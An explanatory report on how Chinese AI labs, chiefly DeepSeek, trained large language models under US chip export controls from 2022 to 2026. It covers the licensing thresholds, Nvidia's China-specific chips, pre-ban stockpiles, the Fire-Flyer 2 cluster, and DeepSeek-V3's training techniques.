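# How Chinese AI labs trained frontier models under US chip export controls

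## What the export controls restrict and what training a model needs

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issues these rules and has changed them every year since. The rules most affect processors from Nvidia, an American company. Over the same four years, Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have continued to train large language models that come close to the best American ones.

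The labs got computing power from several sources. Some had bought Nvidia chips before the rules took effect, and many bought weaker versions that Nvidia designed to fall just outside the rules. Labs also rented clusters in other countries. Other chips reached China without the required licence. The Chinese company Huawei supplied its own Ascend processors. How useful each source was depends on what a training run needs from a chip and which chip qualities the US rules measure.

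The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the controls on security grounds. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it put more weight on large AI models themselves, which it expected to help with weapons design and military planning.

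### What a training run uses

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer combines with a piece of text to predict what comes next. To set those numbers, software first cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Labs call this stage pre-training. They then tune the model with examples and reinforcement learning in a stage called post-training. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

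Almost all of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) say in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that this is why graphics processing units (GPUs) dominate AI. A GPU carries out many simple operations at once, and since 2017 Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have also contained Tensor Cores, units that specialise in multiplying and adding small grids.

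The total amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two floating-point operations (FLOP). Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again, because the program has to trace the error back both to the parameters and to the values that passed between the layers. That adds four more, so:

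training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For now, "active parameters" can mean all of a model's parameters. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic a model uses to relate the tokens in a long text to one another, but it is close enough for comparing training runs.

Training a hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 TFLOPS) with 16-bit numbers. No training run reaches that peak, and the share of it that goes to useful arithmetic is called model FLOP utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, 2,000 H100s would finish training in about 53 days. The same number of H20s, a chip that Nvidia made for China, would need almost a year.

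A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Large parts of the network consist of many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are the ones used for any single token. A model with 600 billion total and 40 billion active parameters needs roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary 40-billion-parameter model, but all 600 billion must still be held in memory.

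Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Labs have usually trained in BF16, which uses 16 bits, while FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Halving the bits halves the memory the numbers occupy and the amount of data moved, and it roughly doubles peak speed on a chip with circuits for the shorter format. It also makes rounding coarser, which can spoil a training run if engineers do not manage it carefully.

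Memory capacity sets the minimum number of chips needed to train a model. In a common 16-bit set-up, each parameter takes about 16 bytes, because the chips store the parameter itself, the adjustment calculated for it and some running averages. The 600-billion-parameter model would need about 9.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 120 H100s at 80 gigabytes each and leave no room for intermediate results.

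Bandwidth is the speed at which data move from memory to the arithmetic units. Data-centre GPUs get it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. This gap is often manageable in training because the chip can use each parameter it fetches on many tokens at once. Inference produces text one token at a time and reuses each parameter much less, so bandwidth often limits its speed.

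Training also depends on the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. A large run spreads one model over hundreds or thousands of GPUs, which must keep exchanging intermediate results and combining the adjustments each has computed from its share of the text. MoE models add to this traffic because the experts for a given token are often on other chips. Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs inside a server, usually eight of them, and a slower network such as InfiniBand connects the servers. A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data, so a weak interconnect lowers utilisation without changing peak speed. Good engineering can recover some of the lost utilisation.

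### The rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

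The October 2022 rule used the same measure under another name, "bits × TOPS". It required a licence for chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security set a presumption of denial for most applications. In the same rule, it restricted the equipment that China would need to make advanced chips at home.

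In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect condition, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data with other chips. BIS also introduced a measure called performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, BIS reasoned, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from more small chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since the 2023 changes, exporters have also needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a site outside the country.

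In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product. This hurt Chinese chip designers more than Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips, because AI processors made in China also need HBM.

The Biden administration's last large step was the "diffusion rule", which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and it added a control on the weights of certain closed AI models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according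 to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

On 9 April 2025 the US government closed China's main legal channel for new Nvidia chips. It told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The government imposed this restriction by notifying Nvidia directly, without adding a new threshold to the published rules.

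The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. BIS named Nvidia's H200 as an example of such a chip.

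The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns chips that never enter China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. The bureau's rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule.

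### Which Nvidia chips passed and which failed

The table compares the main Nvidia chips. Speeds and bandwidths are the published peak figures for the server versions, and those for the A100 and A800 are for the 80-gigabyte models. TPP is calculated from the BF16 speed. "Interconnect" means NVLink.

| Chip | BF16 speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | Status for sale to China |
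|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | Has needed a licence since 2022; case-by-case review possible since January 2026 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 | Free of the licence requirement until autumn 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 | Has needed a licence since 2022; case-by-case review possible since January 2026 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 | Free of the licence requirement until autumn 2023 |
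| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | Free of the licence requirement until April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 900 | Has needed a licence since its launch; case-by-case review possible since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 | Has needed a licence since its launch; presumption of denial |

The thresholds BIS set in 2022 closely match the specifications of an existing chip, the A100. At 16 bits the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 per cent above the performance threshold. Its NVLink speed of 600 gigabytes per second exactly matches the interconnect threshold. The A100 met both conditions, so exporting it required a licence.

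The H800 is a version of the H100. Its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold. But the 2022 rule restricted only chips that also had a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia had cut the H800's NVLink from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The total covered all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including the ordinary PCIe connection to the rest of the server, which added 128 gigabytes per second and brought the H800 to 528. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without a licence. The A800 was likewise a version of the A100 with slower NVLink.

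The interconnect condition in the 2022 rule made some sense, because frontier training takes large clusters that depend on communication between chips, and a chip that communicates poorly should be less useful in one. But the H800's 400 gigabytes per second was slower without being crippling, and the cut left its 16-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth unchanged. A lab could recover much of the loss with software that sent less data between chips, or sent it while the arithmetic units were busy with other work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to a similar view within a year, writing in its 2023 rule that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Once BIS had removed the interconnect condition, the H800's TPP of 15,824 and the A800's 4,992 were each high enough to require a licence.

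Nvidia then designed the H20 for the 2023 thresholds, and here the margins are very thin. The rule has two tiers for data-centre chips:

- The upper tier covers a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A seller could ship these chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for an objection.

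The H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 mark. It uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, with an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, below the nearest limit of 3.2. The chip fell below both tiers, so Nvidia did not have to notify BIS.

In the H20, Nvidia kept or improved the features that the 2023 thresholds did not measure. The chip has the H100's full NVLink speed and more memory bandwidth. It can perform only about 37 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, against the H100's 295, so it is poor for pre-training but rather good for inference. That explains the unusual wording of the April 2025 licence requirement, which referred to memory and interconnect bandwidth but not processing speed. In *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Nellis and Freifeld reported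 for Reuters that officials worried about the use of the chip's fast connections in supercomputers. Interconnect was therefore again a reason to stop a sale, eighteen months after BIS had removed it from the thresholds.

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and Nvidia never slowed it down for China. Its TPP of 15,824 and its bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second are both under the January 2026 ceilings. The newer B200 exceeds both ceilings. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, and it limits shipments of a product to China to half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. Read literally, this cap would exclude any chip that Nvidia sells only in China from case-by-case review.

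This was a large concession on paper. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran's 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, and the BF16 speeds in the table give a ratio of 6.7. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Their calculation is generous because it treats chips under the new ceilings as available, although the H200 still needs a licence and Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China by early December 2026.

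## Chips bought before the rules took effect: High-Flyer's A100 cluster and the A800 orders

The simplest way for a Chinese lab to get Nvidia's best chips was to buy them before the United States required a licence. The US government first restricted the A100 and H100 on 26 August 2022, in a notice to Nvidia six weeks before the October rule. The notice covered "any future export" to China, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). It did not apply to chips already in Chinese data centres, so their owners could keep training with them.

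The best documented of these stockpiles belonged to High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. In 2021 it built Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of about 10,000 A100s.

### Fire-Flyer 2

Nvidia's standard A100 server, the DGX-A100, connects eight chips through NVLink at 600 gigabytes per second and has nine network cards. High-Flyer instead bought its A100s as PCIe cards, which plug into an ordinary server and exchange data over its much slower general-purpose links. Each of about 1,250 servers held eight A100s and one InfiniBand network card. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) explains that popular models at the time had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory. One network card could carry all the traffic from a server's eight chips.

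By An and colleagues' figures, the servers cost 59 per cent as much as DGX servers. The network needed 122 switches instead of 1,320 and cost less than a tenth as much, so the whole cluster cost about half as much as a DGX one. These prices exclude the work of several dozen software developers. Each server drew 2,500 watts instead of 4,200. The chips were slower, however. High-Flyer's PCIe cards multiplied 16-bit matrices at 220 TFLOPS, about 83 per cent of the DGX version's 263. This comparison somewhat overstates the design's performance, because it leaves out communication between chips, where the cheaper servers were weakest.

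Much of that work went into HFReduce, a program for adding up the adjustments that the different chips calculate during training. Nvidia's own software passes the data from GPU to GPU in a ring, which uses almost two units of PCIe bandwidth for each unit of data. HFReduce works differently:

1. Each GPU copies its adjustments into the server's main memory.
2. The server's ordinary processor adds up the eight sets.
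3. The servers exchange and add their totals over the network, in a tree pattern.
4. Each server sends the final result back to its GPUs.

HFReduce uses half as much PCIe bandwidth as Nvidia's software, and the GPUs can keep calculating while the data move. In tests on Fire-Flyer 2, HFReduce combined data across servers at 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's software. It halved the training time of an image-recognition model.

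Large language models needed more communication between chips than this, so DeepSeek later added NVLink bridges, which connect the cards in pairs. Its engineers also staggered the traffic so that the eight chips sharing a network card would not all need it at once. An and colleagues report that 512 chips then took 9.7 seconds per training step on LLaMA-13B, a dense model with 13 billion parameters. Given the size of each step, that works out to a model FLOP utilisation of about 42 per cent.

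The cluster did worse on mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. DeepSeekMoE-16B, which has about 2.8 billion active parameters, took 6.5 seconds per step on 640 chips, and the same calculation gives only about 24 per cent. An and colleagues planned to use one network card per GPU in their next servers, which they designed for MoE training.

Before the United States restricted any of these chips, High-Flyer chose slow links to save money. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had practice working around a weak interconnect before they received H800s.

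An and colleagues list DeepSeek LLM, DeepSeekMath, DeepSeek-VL, DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 among the models the cluster helped train, but don't give its share of the work on each. *DeepSeek-VL* (2024) reports that training the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, which handles images and text, took five days on 512 A100s. Dai, Deng and colleagues used both A100 and H800 clusters for *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), and their A100 servers had cards linked in pairs, as in Fire-Flyer 2. As late as December 2024, DeepSeek trained the largest version of *DeepSeek-VL2* (2024) on 336 A100s in two weeks.

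### The A800 and H800 orders

Larger companies bought many of their chips after the first rules took effect, while Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 without a licence. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of GPUs for 2024 (summarised in Malay Mail, 2023). The $1 billion order worked out at about $10,000 a chip and was for about ten times as many chips as Fire-Flyer 2 had.

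These figures came from unnamed people familiar with the orders. Data Center Dynamics attributed the rush to fear that Washington would soon ban the A800 too. Nvidia said in Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead. Both explanations are probably true, since demand for AI chips was rising everywhere in 2023.

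Some of the chips on order did not arrive. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its next rule on 17 October 2023, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule would take effect thirty days after publication. Lim (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Nvidia had filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the deadline. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule applied to its chips immediately, 24 days early according to TechNode (2023).

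Lim put the 2024 orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu at more than $5 billion, and Nvidia faced having to cancel them. So the 100,000 A800s due in 2023 probably reached China, but most of the 2024 order probably did not, at least as A800s or H800s. The August 2022 restrictions had no grace period. The National (2022) reported that Nvidia got temporary permission to keep supporting American customers of the A100, but that Chinese customers still needed licences.

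### How long a stockpile lasts

A month after the October 2023 rule, executives at Tencent and Baidu told investors that they had enough chips for now. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had been the first to order H800s and could develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations", according to TMTPost's *Tencent Says It Has Enough Chips to Develop AI Model*. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said its reserves would let it keep improving its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for one or two years, according to *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu* (Fan, 2023). Neither said how many chips his company had, and both had reason to reassure shareholders, so their statements are weak evidence of how large the stocks were.

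A stockpile of chips does not run out the way a stockpile of fuel does. It can perform a certain amount of arithmetic each year, and it becomes inadequate when new models need more than that. Fire-Flyer 2 gives an idea of the scale. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, here measured at 16 bits:

10,000 A100s × 312 ÷ 989 ≈ 3,150 H100-equivalents

Comparing measured speeds gives almost the same answer. An and colleagues' cards reached 220 TFLOPS, while *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests in which H100s reached 700 to 750 TFLOPS.

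DeepSeek-V3, the model that made the lab famous, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, as *LLMs4All* (2025) records. Its pre-training therefore took about:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 A100s would do that much arithmetic in about 30 days. At the 24 per cent calculated above for an MoE model, they would need about 51 days. Even 51 days is optimistic, because High-Flyer built Fire-Flyer 2 as two networks of about 600 servers each, with few links between them. One network alone, at 24 per cent utilisation, would take about three and a half months.

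A cluster bought in 2021 could thus have supplied the computing power to train one of the best open models of late 2024. A training run ten times as large, however, would occupy the entire cluster for ten months at 40 per cent utilisation, or almost seventeen months at 24 per cent.

Chips also fall behind as newer ones are released. The A100 was the fastest data-centre chip Nvidia sold in 2021, but the same 10,000 A100s are equivalent to only about 1,400 of the B200s of 2024. Older chips also cost more to run for the same work. Blablová and Rahman's figures imply that a B200 does almost three times as much arithmetic per unit of energy as an A100. The A100 also has no circuits for FP8, the 8-bit number format DeepSeek used in training V3, so using that format doesn't speed up its arithmetic.

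GPU errors on Fire-Flyer 2 mostly caused delays. An and colleagues counted 12,970 in a year, of which about 55 per cent were of types that usually come from software. Another 43 per cent were NVLink errors, mainly at the bridges between cards. Only 57 were serious faults that the chip could not correct, and resetting the GPU or restarting the server clears even those. DeepSeek tested every server weekly and saved each run's progress about every five minutes, so a crash lost little work. Export controls could make repairs harder, however. Nvidia warned in its October 2023 filing that the new rule might affect its support for existing customers.

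Inference takes up more of a stockpile, because a company with a popular model needs chips to run it as well as to train the next one. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek runs V3 and its reasoning model R1 on H800s. One group of 32 chips processes users' prompts, and another group of 144 generates the answers. The smallest complete set therefore takes 176 H800s, and a busy service needs many sets.

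In May 2025, Tencent's Lau said the company would use its chips first for applications that brought "immediate returns" and only then for training (Sun 2025, *Tencent Touts Enough GPU Stockpile for AI Model Training*). That November he said that Tencent had enough chips for its own use, but that its cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies, would be growing faster with more (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*). A company can also stretch its stockpile by running finished models on other hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman.

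In May 2025, eighteen months after his first estimate, Lau still said that Tencent's chips would last for "a few more generations" of training, according to KrASIA's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations"*. Tencent had also ordered H20s in the meantime, so his statement doesn't show that the H800s of 2023 had lasted that long. By November 2026 he was less confident, saying that Chinese companies had less advanced computing power available, whether they rented it abroad or built their own, and that Tencent's next model might take longer, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026).

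### How many chips DeepSeek has

DeepSeek has never published a full count of its chips. It has disclosed the 10,000 A100s in the Fire-Flyer 2 cluster and the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, which together are equivalent to about 5,200 H100s.

The best-known outside estimate is much higher. In *DeepSeek Debates*, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that it believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and said that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. heise's *DeepSeek* breaks down SemiAnalysis's figures by chip type and includes the A100s, for a total of 60,000. The table converts these figures into H100-equivalents.

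| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,150 | DeepSeek's own paper |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | SemiAnalysis estimate; DeepSeek has disclosed a run on 2,048 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | SemiAnalysis estimate; Nvidia says DeepSeek used H800s, not H100s |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | SemiAnalysis estimate |
| Total | 60,000 | about 28,000 | |

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise suggests he may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation, and Patel and colleagues warned against the same mistake. The distinction matters because the 60,000 chips SemiAnalysis estimated have little more than half the computing speed of 50,000 H100s.

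The H100s are the most disputed part of the estimate. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of them after the controls began, while Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News. In September 2025, DeepSeek said it had trained R1 on 512 H800s after preparing with a smaller model on A100s. Nvidia confirmed that those H800s had arrived before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. These statements cover only the chips used for R1 and don't establish what else DeepSeek owned.

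Early buying cannot explain any H100s DeepSeek has. Nvidia still called the H100 "forthcoming" in its August 2022 filing, so the licence requirement was in place before the chip went on sale. If SemiAnalysis is right about these 10,000 chips, DeepSeek either had access to them outside China or got them from someone who had exported them without a licence.

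## DeepSeek-V3: training on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and published its weights online. In the company's own tests, it beat the other open models and came close to the best closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek's papers and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) both name the H800, though some later accounts wrongly say V3 was built for the H20.

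DeepSeek described the run in unusual detail. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the model and its training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, May 2025), written by members of the same team, explains how the hardware influenced the design.

The H800 is weaker than the H100 only in its NVLink, which connects GPUs inside a server more slowly, and in its 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but language models hardly use. A V3 feature that saves arithmetic or memory would therefore be just as useful on an H100. Only a feature that compensates for the slower NVLink addresses the limit Nvidia introduced to comply with the export rules.

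The controls also seem to have limited the size of the cluster. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" it deployed just over 2,000. They don't name the rules, and DeepSeek may have had more H800s elsewhere. Still, a lab with 2,000 chips has more reason to economise than one with 20,000, regardless of the limits of the chip itself.

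### Small experts and a shared one

V3 has 61 layers. Each contains an attention part, which relates a token to the ones before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In 58 layers, the feed-forward part is a mixture of experts, with 256 "routed" experts and one shared expert. Each token goes through the shared expert and eight of the routed experts.

An expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters:

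256 experts × 58 layers × 44 million ≈ 654 billion

The routed experts make up almost all of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses nine experts in every mixture-of-experts layer, and these account for 23 billion of the 37 billion parameters it activates.

Engineers call these small experts fine-grained. DeepSeek could have used the same amount of arithmetic with 32 experts, each eight times as large, by sending every token to one of them. But each token would then have had only 32 options, compared with about 400 trillion ways to pick eight experts from 256. More combinations let the experts specialise more narrowly. The shared expert handles what nearly every token needs, so the others do not each have to learn it.

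A layer processes each token in four steps:

1. It compares the token's vector, the list of 7,168 numbers that represents the token, with a vector belonging to each routed expert. This gives every expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight and the shared expert each process the token.
4. It adds up the results, weighting each routed expert by its share of the eight scores.

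Without correction, training tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. The chips that hold those experts become a bottleneck, and the remaining experts learn little. Engineers usually correct this with an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven loads added to the error that training tries to reduce. However, a strong penalty makes the model worse because it also pulls tokens away from the experts that suit them.

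DeepSeek's program balances the load mainly by adding a small bias to each expert's score when it selects eight experts for a token. After every training step, it lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount. Suppose a token scores 0.62 with an overloaded expert and 0.60 with an underloaded one, and only one of its eight places is left. After 15 steps, the adjusted scores are 0.605 and 0.615, so the token goes to the underloaded expert. The program still uses the original 0.60 to weight that expert's output. DeepSeek also kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, and it froze the biases for the last 500 billion training tokens.

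V3's mixture-of-experts (MoE) design reduces arithmetic but doesn't make up for the H800's slower NVLink. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 needs about 250 billion FLOP per training token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses every parameter for every token. The saving would be the same on an H100. If anything, the H800 is a poor match for this design, because an MoE model sends more data between chips than a dense one.

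### At most four servers per token

DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, 32 experts to a server. A token's eight experts could each be in a different server, in which case its data would have to cross the network eight times.

The InfiniBand network between servers is the slowest link in the cluster. Each GPU's InfiniBand card carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, of which about 40 are usable. An H800's NVLink carries 200 in each direction (the 400 in the specifications counts both), of which about 160 are usable. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to being sent to at most four servers. For each server, the program adds the token's two highest scores among the experts on that server. It keeps the four servers with the highest sums and picks the token's eight experts from those.

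A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server it visits, and NVLink then passes it to the GPUs there that need it. Limiting each token to four servers halves the maximum number of crossings, from eight to four. In the time InfiniBand takes to deliver a token to a server, NVLink can pass it to an average of 3.2 experts there (160 GB/s ÷ 50 GB/s = 3.2). V3 could therefore have used up to 13 routed experts per token across four servers without increasing communication time.

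The four-server limit saves InfiniBand traffic, which would be at least as worthwhile on an H100 as on an H800. Zhao and colleagues present the limit as a design for the H800, whose links inside a server are about four times as fast as those between servers. But the H800's InfiniBand is no slower than the H100's, and on an H100, with NVLink at 450 gigabytes per second each way, the ratio would be nine to one. The H800 does lack spare capacity inside the server, where an H100 could pass each token on to about twice as many experts in the same time.

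DeepSeek says it put eight InfiniBand cards in each server, one per GPU, to compensate for the slower NVLink. This was a normal arrangement for the chip, since Nvidia's own H100 servers also have eight. But it was a large change for DeepSeek, because eight A100s had shared one card in Fire-Flyer 2.

DeepSeek saved money on switches by connecting each of the eight GPUs in a server to a separate network, small enough to need only two layers of switches. It estimated that this costs about $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. In a test on 2,048 GPUs, V3 trained at practically the same speed as it did on a conventional layout.

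### Compressed attention memory

When a model generates text, each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For each earlier token, the software stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time. It stores a separate pair for each attention head, one of the many units within a layer that compare tokens in parallel. The chip has to read all these stored keys and values, known as the KV cache, from memory for every token it produces.

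V3 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. Ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek had introduced in its previous model, stores a single compressed list of 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values of all the heads. It also stores 64 numbers that carry information about the token's position. At two bytes per number:

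(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 70 kilobytes per token

Ordinary attention with the same heads would take about 4 megabytes per token, 57 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 uses. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would then need 400 gigabytes of memory instead of 7, and an H800 has 80. Most other models save memory in a simpler way, by having several heads share the same keys and values. Zhao and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B still needs 327 kilobytes per token and Llama 3.1 405B needs 516.

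An H800's memory is as large and as fast as an H100's, so MLA has nothing to do with Nvidia's cut. MLA mainly makes inference cheaper. Its benefit in pre-training is smaller. V3 also compresses the queries, the lists that the model compares with the keys, so intermediate results take up less memory.

### Hiding communication behind computation

The clearest effect of the slower NVLink was that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training. This technique splits each large multiplication among several GPUs, usually in the same server, which then exchange partial results in every layer. It saves memory on each chip but needs fast links. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided it because it is inefficient with limited NVLink bandwidth.

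DeepSeek split the model's layers among 16 groups of 128 GPUs, and each batch of text passed from group to group as on an assembly line. Within a group, it spread each layer's experts over sets of 64 GPUs. To fit the model onto the chips, it also had to save memory in other ways, for example by recalculating some intermediate results when they were needed again and by keeping a running average of the parameters in the servers' ordinary memory.

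This arrangement can leave chips idle for two reasons. Sending tokens to experts in other servers took about as long as the calculations themselves, so chips that did one and then the other would have spent only about half their time calculating. An assembly line also has gaps, which engineers call bubbles, because the last group of chips waits for the first batch to arrive and the first group sits idle while the last batch finishes.

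DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, reduces both kinds of waiting. Training consists of a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which traces the errors back through the layers. DualPipe runs a forward pass on one small batch alongside a backward pass on another. It divides each layer's work into attention, "dispatch" (sending tokens to their experts), the experts' calculations, and "combine" (returning the results). While the network carries data for one batch, most of the GPU's arithmetic units process the other.

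DualPipe also feeds batches into the assembly line from both ends. In an ordinary pipeline with 16 groups, the idle time per step is:

(16 − 1) × (F + B)

Here F and B are the times that one group needs for a forward and a backward pass. In DualPipe the idle time is:

(16 ÷ 2 − 1) × (P + B − 3W)

P is the time for an overlapping pair of passes, and W is the part of the backward pass that calculates the adjustments to the weights. The multiplier falls from 15 to 7, but this requires the cluster to hold two copies of the model's parameters.

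DualPipe appears to have worked well. A training step on the 2,048 GPUs took a measured 19.9 seconds. The chips ran forward and backward passes together for 14 of those seconds and sat idle in pipeline bubbles for 2.1 seconds, about a tenth of the total.

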